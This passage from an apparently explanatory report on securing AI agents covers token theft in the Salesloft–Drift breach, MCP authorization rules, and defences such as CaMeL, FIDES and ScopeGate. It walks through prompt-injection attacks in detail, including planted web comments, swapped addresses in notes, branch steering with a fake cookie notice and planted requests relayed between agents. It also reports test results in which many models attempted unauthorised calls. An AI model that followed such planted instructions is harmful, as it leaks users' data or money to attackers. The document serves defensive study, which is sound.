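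An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning the server accepts it from anyone who holds it. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a working-group report to which Alan Karp contributed, calls such tokens dangerous at any layer of a system of agents. Zagidulin and Caballero write that "a stolen bearer token is as good as the original", and tokens tend to turn up in logs and agents' context. They prefer tokens that work only with a secret key, which a program more predictable than the agent should hold on its behalf.

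Revoking a stolen token does not always disable it immediately. Some servers check each token with the authorization server, so they reject a revoked token right away. Others verify the token's digital signature themselves, which is faster, but they accept a revoked token until it expires. If the mailbox server worked this way and tokens lasted an hour, a thief could keep using a stolen token for up to an hour after the secretary noticed the theft.

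### From Salesloft's GitHub account to Salesforce

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, acquired Drift in 2024. Companies typically connect Drift's AI chatbot to other systems to keep track of their dealings with customers, according to The Record. One of those systems is Salesforce, where many companies store customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

Two first-hand accounts cover different parts of the breach. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for security notices, summarises Mandiant's investigation into how the attacker got the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, describes what the attacker did with them.

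| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows |
| After that | The attacker entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker used tokens from Drift Email to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
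| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google warned that the theft also affected Drift's other connections |
| 5 September | Salesloft took Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift came back, though without some of its connections |

The Salesforce data included accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. After exporting it, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think collecting credentials was the main purpose. If so, the attacker wanted the customer records mostly as a way into other systems. Their advisory doesn't report any later break-in that used credentials found in the search.

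Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure may include companies from which the attacker took nothing of value.

The breach was larger than first estimated. On 26 August, Google's advisory repeated Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. By 28 August, Google had confirmed the theft of Drift Email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. It also revoked the email tokens, almost three weeks after the attacker had used them. The damage in Google Workspace was small because the tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same company.

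How the attacker got from GitHub to AWS is less clear. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained this or how the attacker got into the GitHub account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft stored deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled GitHub could also control AWS. Mandiant's final summary fits this argument because it mentions the theft of secrets from environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, but it does not identify which secret gave access to AWS.

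Salesloft could cut off the OAuth connections itself by replacing the keys that identified Drift. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, had to revoke each key themselves at the connected service.

### A breach that did not need a model

Drift's chatbot played no part in the theft, so the case is not evidence of how easily an attacker can manipulate a model. Tokens from a product with no AI in it would have worked just as well. The attacker sent requests straight to Salesforce, so confirmation dialogs could not have stopped the theft.

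The case is still relevant to how companies connect agents to their data. SpecterOps points out that Drift's customers probably saw it as just another approved app in Salesforce, but connecting it made the security of their records depend on Salesloft's cloud. An agent becomes more useful with each service it can reach, so companies that host agents have commercial reasons to collect such tokens. The secretary could choose a careful assistant and still have the club's mail stolen if the company that runs it stores its tokens badly.

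Some ordinary precautions might have reduced the harm. Salesloft told the companies Drift connected to that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of network addresses, and that they should treat any other traffic as suspect. A service that enforced this list would have refused the attacker's requests, some of which came through the anonymity network Tor. The list would not have stopped requests sent from inside Drift's own environment. Narrower scopes could also have helped, if Drift did not need to read whole tables of support cases. Short-lived access tokens would have helped less, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens.

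### Three rules for MCP servers

MCP's main rules about tokens predate the breach. The March 2025 MCP specification based authorization on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard. In June, Model Context Protocol (2025) added the requirement that a client name the server it is requesting a token for.

The rules do not cover every MCP server. Authorization is optional, and a server that the host starts on the user's own computer is supposed to take its credentials from its environment instead. Long-lived keys in settings files therefore fall outside the rules.

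#### Tokens for one server only

Suppose the secretary's assistant uses two MCP servers, one for the mailbox and one for the file store, and both accept tokens from the same authorization server. If a token did not indicate which server it was valid for, anyone who ran or broke into the file server could take the token the assistant sent there and use it on the mailbox server.

RFC 8707, an internet standard, lets the client prevent this by naming the server it means to use. The authorization server can then record that server in the token as its audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) obliges clients to name the server in every token request and obliges servers to reject tokens issued for anyone else. In simplified form, server s should carry out operation o for a caller with token t only if

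t is genuine and unexpired, audience(t) = s, and o ∈ scope(t).

A token for the file server fails the second condition at the mailbox. This protection depends partly on the authorization server, which may not support RFC 8707. Clients must still name the server they want the token for, so that the protection takes effect once the authorization server adds support.

None of the conditions concerns who is holding t. Audience binding would not have stopped the Drift attacker, who presented Salesforce tokens to Salesforce.

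#### No forwarding of tokens

The file server may be a proxy server, which fetches the club's files from a storage company whenever the assistant requests them. The simplest design would be to forward the assistant's token to the storage company, but MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. A client with a token for the storage company could connect to it directly, bypassing any limits and monitoring on the file server. The storage company's logs might show the requests as coming from the wrong program. And if the file server forwarded tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token could extract data through it.

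Under the rule, the file server accepts only tokens issued for it and obtains a second token from the storage company for its requests there. A thief who copies the assistant's token cannot use it at the storage company but can still use it to send requests to the file server until it expires.

The rule has a drawback that the guide does not discuss. A proxy that serves many users now has to keep a storage token for each of them, which is the position Drift was in. A thief who broke into the proxy would find all of those tokens in one place, and the storage service would accept each of them.

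#### Consent for each client

The proxy also creates what MCP's documents call the confused deputy problem. Every client needs an ID at the authorization server that issues its tokens. The proxy has a single ID at the storage company and uses it for all the assistants it serves. The assistants may be able to register with the proxy automatically and get their own IDs.

When the secretary first approves the proxy, the storage company's authorization server may set a cookie in the browser so that it doesn't have to request consent again. An attacker can then register a client with the proxy and send the secretary a link that starts a new login. If the secretary clicks it, the server recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy completes the login and sends the resulting code to the attacker, who can use it to access the files as the secretary.

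This attack doesn't involve a model either. The secretary had agreed to let the proxy fetch files for one assistant, but the cookie recorded only an agreement with the proxy. Hardy's compiler failed in much the same way, because its requests did not indicate whose authority they were meant to use.

To prevent this attack, MCP requires the proxy to ask for consent itself before it contacts the storage company. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. For a new client, it must show the user a page with the client's name, the scopes it wants and the address where the proxy will send the code. The proxy must also check that the browser returning from the storage company belongs to someone who approved that page. It does this with a random value, which it may set only after the approval, because setting it earlier would let an attacker bypass the page.

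Vulners' *CVE-2026-27124 FastMCP* lists a missing consent check in the GitHub login proxy of FastMCP, a widely used framework for building MCP servers. The flaw affects versions before 3.2.0.

A consent page also works only if it names the right program, and it may name the wrong one when the program runs on the user's own computer. Such a program often receives its authorization code at a localhost address. A malicious program on the same computer can claim a well-known assistant's identity and give its own localhost address, and the secretary would then see the genuine assistant's name. MCP requires authorization servers to display the host name to which the code will go and recommends an extra warning when it is localhost, but few users will understand what that means.

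#### The rules applied to two services

| Misuse | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A thief presents the file server's token to the mailbox server | Tokens for one server only | The mailbox server refuses it |
| The file server forwards the assistant's token to the storage company | No forwarding | The file server has to obtain a separate token |
| An attacker's client relies on the secretary's earlier approval of the proxy | Consent for each client | The secretary sees a page that names the new client |
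| A thief presents the mailbox token to the mailbox server | None, apart from the advice to keep tokens short-lived | It works until it expires or somebody revokes it |
| A comment on a web page leads the assistant to copy mail into a shared folder | None | Both servers accept the assistant's requests |

### The revision of 28 July 2026

The July 2026 revision kept these three rules and added requirements for clients. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now keep the credentials from each authorization server separate and never present them to another authorization server. They must also check which authorization server sent a reply, if the reply identifies the server.

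This check is meant to stop a mix-up attack. An assistant may use a dozen authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the assistant send that server a code issued by an honest one. The random secret from step 2 of the login does not prevent this, because the assistant would send the secret to the attacker too. Under the new rule, before opening the browser, the assistant records which authorization server should reply, and it rejects a reply that names a different one. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) observes that OAuth developed around many clients using one authorization server, whereas in MCP one client uses many, which gives an attacker more chances to confuse the client.

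Authorization servers do not yet have to identify themselves in their replies. If a server does not identify itself and has not announced that it will, the client continues without checking the server's identity. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to require this identification.

The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets an attacker get a client ID from a proxy automatically. In the replacement, the client's ID is a web address from which the authorization server reads a description of the client. This should eventually remove one of the conditions for the confused deputy attack on proxies. But MCP's policy is to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, and the attack still works on a proxy that supports the old method and does not ask for consent.

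The biggest change made the protocol stateless. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could give the client a session ID to send with later requests. Now each request is independent. A server that has to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, gives the model a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary input to its next tool call.

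Critics say this moves security work from the protocol to developers. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai welcome the end of session IDs, which a thief could use to impersonate a user. But they warn that a server may trust handles an attacker can guess, or unsigned information a client supplies about itself. They also worry about new headers that name the tool outside the request body, because a gateway might approve the tool in the header while the server runs a different one from the body. The revision defines an error for this mismatch, so a server that compares the two can refuse the request.

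*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) goes further and calls a handle that an attacker has planted or read through prompt injection "a valid credential", but this is true only if the server ignores MCP's guidance. Under that guidance, a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and it should tie each handle to the user named in the access token, so that a stranger who copied the secretary's handle could not use it.

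Kale and Akamai are right that nothing in the protocol makes a developer follow this guidance. The shift is smaller than they suggest, though, because developers already had to protect session IDs. Unlike session IDs, handles pass through the model's context, where planted text can reach them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers see this as an advantage, since the model can carry a handle from one tool to the next. But tying handles to a user does not prevent an injection from making the secretary's own assistant use the wrong one of the secretary's handles. The handle and the token would belong to the same person, so the server would carry out the request.

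### Valid tokens for both services

Access tokens have the same problem. Suppose someone leaves a comment on the museum's page telling the assistant to copy the members' emails into a folder that the club shares with outsiders. The assistant uses one token to read the mail and another to write the files. It sends each token to the server it is meant for, so both requests meet every condition the servers check. The storage company's logs show an approved program doing what the secretary allowed it to do.

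Fewer scopes would limit what an attacker could do through the comment. A draft of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises servers to start clients with a few low-risk permissions and to ask for more when an operation needs them. But two other parts of the rules can lead clients to request more scopes than an operation needs. If a server does not specify which scopes an operation needs, the client asks for every scope the server lists. And when a client needs an additional scope, it should also request all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. An assistant that once needed to send an email may therefore still be able to do so when it later reads a stranger's web page.

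Even a well-chosen scope gives only coarse control. Tigera, which sells software for controlling agents, compares a scope to a key that lets its holder into a building but doesn't limit what they do inside. A company might want its reporting agent to read a ledger but never transfer money, or to transfer only small amounts, and MCP has no rule that checks each call against such limits. The token also identifies the application that hosts an agent rather than the agent itself, so the server could not use it to distinguish between two hundred agents in one application.

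In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), Kale proposes checking each tool's action against the user's request. In his example, a user asks for a summary of a PDF, and hidden text in the document makes the agent change a customer's email address and reset the password. To prevent this, the program around the model would sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. Each tool would compare that record with what it was about to do, and a change of email address would not match a request for a summary.

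This should work well when a request clearly implies one operation. It is harder to apply to "deal with the club's mail", which could call for almost any operation the mailbox offers. If the model decided which operations such a request included, an injection could influence that decision. The record also leaves out the operation's inputs. In the first WhatsApp demonstration, the user asked to send a message and the agent sent one, so the record would have matched even though the message went to the attacker.

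## CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL checks where the inputs to each tool call came from, whereas Kale proposes recording the user's request. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its check runs outside the model, so it still works when planted text has misled the model.

### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the design to his own proposal from 2023, in which an assistant uses two models. A planning model can call tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs a program line by line:

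1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program, in a restricted form of the programming language Python, with every tool call the request might need.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in the form the program specified.
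4. The interpreter stores the value with a label, and the planning model does not see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the label has two parts. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "readers" records who may see it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they do not give a program that holds them access to anything. They are a form of provenance tracking, which Rajani and colleagues proved can stop attacks that Hardy's capabilities do not.

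In CaMeL, the planning model, which chooses the tool calls, reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. CaMeL can therefore label only the extracted values as untrusted, rather than everything the assistant writes. The design may also help privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer, and the company hosting the planning model would never see the user's mail.

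### An address in the meeting notes

CaMeL's developers use the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose the secretary makes this request about a route map, and the notes are in a folder that several members can edit. The planning model writes a program that finds the latest notes, extracts the document's name, extracts Bob's address, fetches the document, and sends it to that address.

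If the notes are honest, both values are correct and the map can go to Bob.

Suppose someone has added an instruction to email the membership list to a stranger. The planning model never reads it, so the program has no extra step for sending the list. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a document name or an address. Separating the two models is enough to keep the instruction from adding a tool call.

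They are not enough if someone has replaced Bob's address in the notes with another one. The notes then contain no malicious instruction, and the quarantined model extracts the false address as it was asked to. Willison's original design would send the map to that address, a flaw he did not notice until he read the CaMeL paper. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from the notes, so a policy can stop the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same protection against an altered file name.

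How much the check catches depends on the policy. One option is for the assistant to ask the secretary before sending a document unless the recipient's address is in the secretary's contacts. Another is to ask before sending document d to recipient r unless r ∈ readers(d), meaning that r may already read d.

| What the notes contain | Policy based on contacts | Policy based on permitted readers |
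|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual address | Sends the map | Asks, unless Bob can already read the map |
| A new address for Bob | Asks | Asks |
| An added instruction to mail the membership list | Adds no extra email | Adds no extra email |
| A stranger's address in place of Bob's | Asks | Asks |
| Another member's address in place of Bob's | Sends the map to the wrong person | Asks, unless that member can already read the map |
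| Bob's address, but the name of the membership list | Sends the list to Bob | Asks, unless Bob can already read the list |

The second policy catches more, but it would probably interrupt the honest request too, since Bob may have asked for the map because he had no access to it. Neither policy can distinguish Bob's new address from a stranger's, so the secretary has to check, perhaps by phoning Bob. The assistant can at least report that the address came from the notes, which the confirmation dialog in the WhatsApp demonstration did not show.

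### Tests with AgentDojo

Researchers most often test CaMeL and similar defences on AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Its 97 user tasks range from counting a day's appointments to paying a bill described in a file. Each attack plants instructions where the agent will find them, with a goal such as sending money to the attacker. Ordinary code checks whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved, because planted text could also fool a language model acting as judge.

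The benchmark pairs every task with every attack in the same environment, which originally gave 629 cases. It has since gained more attacks on office work. With the environments in the order above, it now has

40 × 14 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 949 cases.

CaMeL's developers wrote that their design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in the developers' tests. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's text, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's developers consider the second case outside the system's scope because the user chose to let the file determine the payment.

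In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) later tested CaMeL on newer models. They divided each environment's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL on each one. They turned CaMeL's policies off, so the results show the effect of planning before reading anything untrusted.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL, no policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
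| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AgentDojo is now too easy a benchmark to measure what CaMeL adds to GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero attack success rate as proof of immunity, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model. The protection from a fixed plan does not depend on how the attacker words an instruction.

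That protection makes the agent less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Turning the policies on costs more. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each:

| Model | Tasks solved with policies off | Tasks solved with policies on |
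|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Five attacks succeeded in the 622 attacked runs that finished with policies off, and none succeeded in the 588 that finished with policies on. The policies removed a small remaining risk but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Banking is an unfavourable case, though, because so many of its tasks involve paying someone named in a file.

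*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across all four environments. No attack on CaMeL succeeded in 629 cases, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, it needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

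### Plans written before the data arrives

Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program too early. An ordinary agent can make an extra call when a result shows that it needs one, but CaMeL can only follow branches already in the program. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to write fuller tool descriptions. CaMeL is poorly suited to a request such as "deal with the club's mail" because the steps depend on what the mail contains.

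A planning model may try to solve this by writing a program that can do anything. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and chose the matching tool. Whoever controlled the file then controlled the agent, much as if it had no defence. Only policies, which this test left out, could have limited the damage.

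The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many situations, such as a browser that was already open or a cookie notice covering the page. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models that did not have this restriction.

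Foerster and colleagues also found a weakness they call branch steering, in which an attacker cannot add a step to the program but can influence which existing step runs. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program had a branch for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Policies against this are hard to write because a click can have many different effects, whereas a policy for sending email can check the recipient.

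One way to protect an agent is to limit what it can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a paper by 11 researchers who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That limit seems acceptable for a company that needs an agent for one routine job, but less so for someone who wants a general assistant.

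### Influence that the labels miss

CaMeL's labels can miss data that influenced a value. CaMeL marks a value as secret when secret data makes the program change it, but Garby and colleagues point out that it adds no mark when secret data makes the program leave the value alone, although the unchanged value can reveal just as much. For example, a program could use a bank balance to decide whether a value stays at "yes", then send an email that depends on that value. The researchers also found that CaMeL could treat the result as trusted when untrusted data was inserted into fixed text.

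A second leak comes from retries. When a policy blocks a program, doing so can reveal one fact about the secret data. CaMeL restarts failed programs from outside the tracked part of the system, so repeated attempts could in principle reveal the whole secret. CaMeL also censors the error messages it returns to the planning model, but this isn't guaranteed to stop every leak.

These leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, because the attacker needs a program with the right structure and the planning model writes the program before any planted text can reach it. They still matter because CaMeL's main selling point is a guarantee. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking rules are correct.

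Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical weakness in how agents pass instructions to each other. They used one agent to coordinate the work, another to read a database and a third to send messages, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted request to email a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted request, in its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and planned the extra email.

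Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their AgentDojo tests worked this way. They fix this by passing instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the labels on the data. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models, but the agents' average completion rate on AssetOpsBench tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL.

### FIDES: planning one step at a time

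FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses similar labels but does not require a complete program at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and record who may read it. A value made from x and y is untrusted if either of them is, and

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

They describe two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it. It may send data to a group of recipients R only if every recipient is allowed to read that data, or R ⊆ readers(data).

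The planner in FIDES chooses each call after seeing the trusted results of earlier ones. If a result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose the secretary asks the assistant to check three new emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The assistant fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their text in a variable.
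2. A quarantined model reads them and may answer only yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner sees the answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

A stranger can still cause a false meeting to appear in the calendar, but a yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction to the planner. The policy has to make an exception for this answer because it comes from untrusted text. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at one run cannot tell whether such an exception let through a harmless answer or a leak.

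On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent, 21 on FIDES without policies and none on FIDES with them. The policies were necessary because the planner can choose to open a hidden variable and read the planted text. Applying the same policies to an ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but usually at a higher cost:

| Environment | Tasks solved with no defence | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
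|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policies allowed many of its tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES solved 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

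FIDES restricts where data goes but not what someone can infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking such inferences would rule out most public actions after an agent had read anything private. FIDES also doesn't ensure that a summary is accurate, since planted text can still make the quarantined model leave something out.

### Who writes the policies and answers the questions

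CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about this because he finds such rules hard to think through. *SPA* (2026) adds that a guarantee built on separate policies for each tool is only as good as those policies. If the secretary's mailbox has a careful policy but a new calendar tool has none, a calendar invitation could send a stranger data that the mailbox policy would block in an email.

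CaMeL's policies also apply to only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a security specialist to approve any decision to disconnect a computer from the network. Their extension checks the whole program before it starts and rejects it if any path disconnects a computer without approval. The planning model can then repair the program before any work is wasted running it.

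A less strict approach, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement, has the planning model specify in advance which untrusted values the program may treat as trusted. Their agent solved 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on, though it enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs across three models, both by changing a file that the user had told the agent to use for a payment. Endorsement helps with such tasks because it lets the agent act on the file's contents, so it cannot also protect against a file whose contents are false.

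Otherwise the system has to ask the user. Labels can reduce how often it asks, because harmless calls no longer need approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that agents that checked labels asked for approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an agent that didn't, while completing as many tasks. A planner that also knew the policies, and could avoid calls they would block, asked up to 2.9 times less often. *APPA* (2026) describes software that looks for a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks a call.

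*SPIDES* (2026), a defence similar to CaMeL for agents that use a web browser, needed 1.84 user approvals per completed task. A rival system needed only 0.22, but more attacks succeeded because it checked only information passing between sites. The *SPIDES* tests assumed a user who always recognised an unsafe request. Real users are less reliable, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information they need may not be in the action they are asked to approve. In the secretary's case, the email to Bob looks normal, and the evidence that someone changed the address is in the history of the notes.

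Microsoft has begun to put these ideas into products. It released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in May 2026, as *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an optional feature of GitHub's MCP server that labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and from private ones as private and trusted. The feature blocks an agent that has read both kinds from posting publicly, which would have stopped the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub. An agent that has read only public repositories can work without interruption.

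These labels are coarse, because a private repository may contain text that someone copied from a stranger's email. More detailed labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer two emails. Priya's email contains confidential sales figures, and Marco asks about them in his. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking.

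The agent can apply such rules only if each tool supplies labels or the developer adds them. Microsoft offers a gateway for servers that supply none, but someone must still write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy. The version in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers, so it could not yet track a phone number from the club's mailbox to its public website.

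## Checking every tool call: an audit of agent frameworks and AgentCap

CaMeL makes an agent plan its work in advance. A less disruptive approach leaves the agent unchanged and puts a check between the agent and its tools. The model can request any call, but ordinary code determines whether the tool runs.

### Which tools, and which values

Such a check can test whether an agent may use a tool at all, or whether it may make a call with particular values. The secretary's assistant has permission to send email, but that doesn't mean it should send the membership list to the café.

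The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate what happens when a developer checks only the tool. Patients logged in and asked about their records, and the model fetched them with a tool that accepted a patient number. The tool returned the record for any number, so a patient who asked for someone else's record got it. Quarkslab then instructed the model to use only the logged-in patient's records. The direct request now failed, but the model still retrieved another patient's data when it followed instructions hidden in a web page.

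Quarkslab fixed the tool so that it compares the requested patient number with the logged-in patient. A shorter version of the fix accepts no patient number, so the model can't choose the patient. The fix works because patients aren't allowed to see each other's records. A similar check would not stop the message to the café, because the secretary is allowed to send it.

### What three frameworks check by default

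Many developers build agents on a framework that runs the loop for them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June 2026 audit of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for code that checks the actual values in a call after the model requests it and before the tool runs, and refuses the call if it isn't authorised.

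| Framework | Limits which tools the agent can call | What it does with the values by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Yes | Usually checks their format, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | Yes | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Yes, through a list of actions and the limits on the Stripe key | Forwards amounts, customers and other payment details |

Mellafe Zuvic calls the limit on tools "capability gating", although it involves no capabilities in Hardy's sense. All three frameworks had this gating, but none authorised individual values by default. A format check that rejects an account number with a missing digit will still accept a thief's correctly formatted number.

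Developers can add the missing check themselves. LangChain offers a component that asks a person for approval, and the author of a LlamaIndex tool can make the tool request confirmation. The audit therefore describes design choices, not vulnerabilities, in frameworks that leave authorisation to developers. It covered only public code, so Stripe's own remote MCP server may have more checks.

The frameworks' developers have a reasonable excuse, because a general library cannot know which accounts a shop trusts. But the library could still block a payment tool until the shop's developer supplied a rule. Forgetting the rule would then prevent all payments instead of allowing payments to any account.

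### Cheap models and plausible requests

A missing check matters only if models request calls they shouldn't. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with planted instructions that presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted an unauthorised call or revealed a planted marker. The mean success rate was 60.3 per cent for 12 low-cost models and 18.9 per cent for 15 flagship models. The test system let nothing out, so these rates measure attempts, not completed thefts.

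Results varied widely within each group. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The source gives no confidence intervals for the two means, and all the cases were short exchanges. Mellafe Zuvic infers that companies use cheaper models for high-volume work, which seems likely, but the tests did not measure this. If so, an agent that handles thousands of refunds may be more vulnerable than the flagship models that usually appear in safety reports.

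In separate tests, presenting the action as part of the task usually made models much more likely to attempt it. Gemma 3 12B ignored every crude instruction but attempted the action in 57.1 per cent of cases when it seemed relevant. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7 to 45.9 per cent. Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish fell from 24 to 4 per cent, possibly because of how the test parsed its tool requests. A developer who tests a model only with crude injections could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe.

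### ScopeGate and the changed payout account

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate. Suppose a shop's agent can change the bank account that receives the shop's income, and a planted message leads the model to request a change to the attacker's account. In a simulated shop, LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate refused the same request. It works through these checks:

1. The policy must list the tool. The shop's policy lists the one for changing the payout account, so the request continues.
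2. Each restricted value must be on its list of permitted values. The only permitted account is the shop's own, so ScopeGate refuses the request here.
3. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Some calls must also have a key, supplied by trusted code, that identifies the operation and helps prevent repeats.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any request that causes an error during checking.

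It makes no difference why the model requested the change. ScopeGate would also refuse if someone had tampered with the model during training.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed cases, including disguised account names, altered tool names and strange amounts, and the final version allowed none of them. An earlier version had let one through, in which the amount was NaN ("not a number"), the value programs use for the result of an invalid calculation. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the ceiling lets NaN pass. The corrected rule accepts an amount only if it lies within the permitted range, so it refuses NaN.

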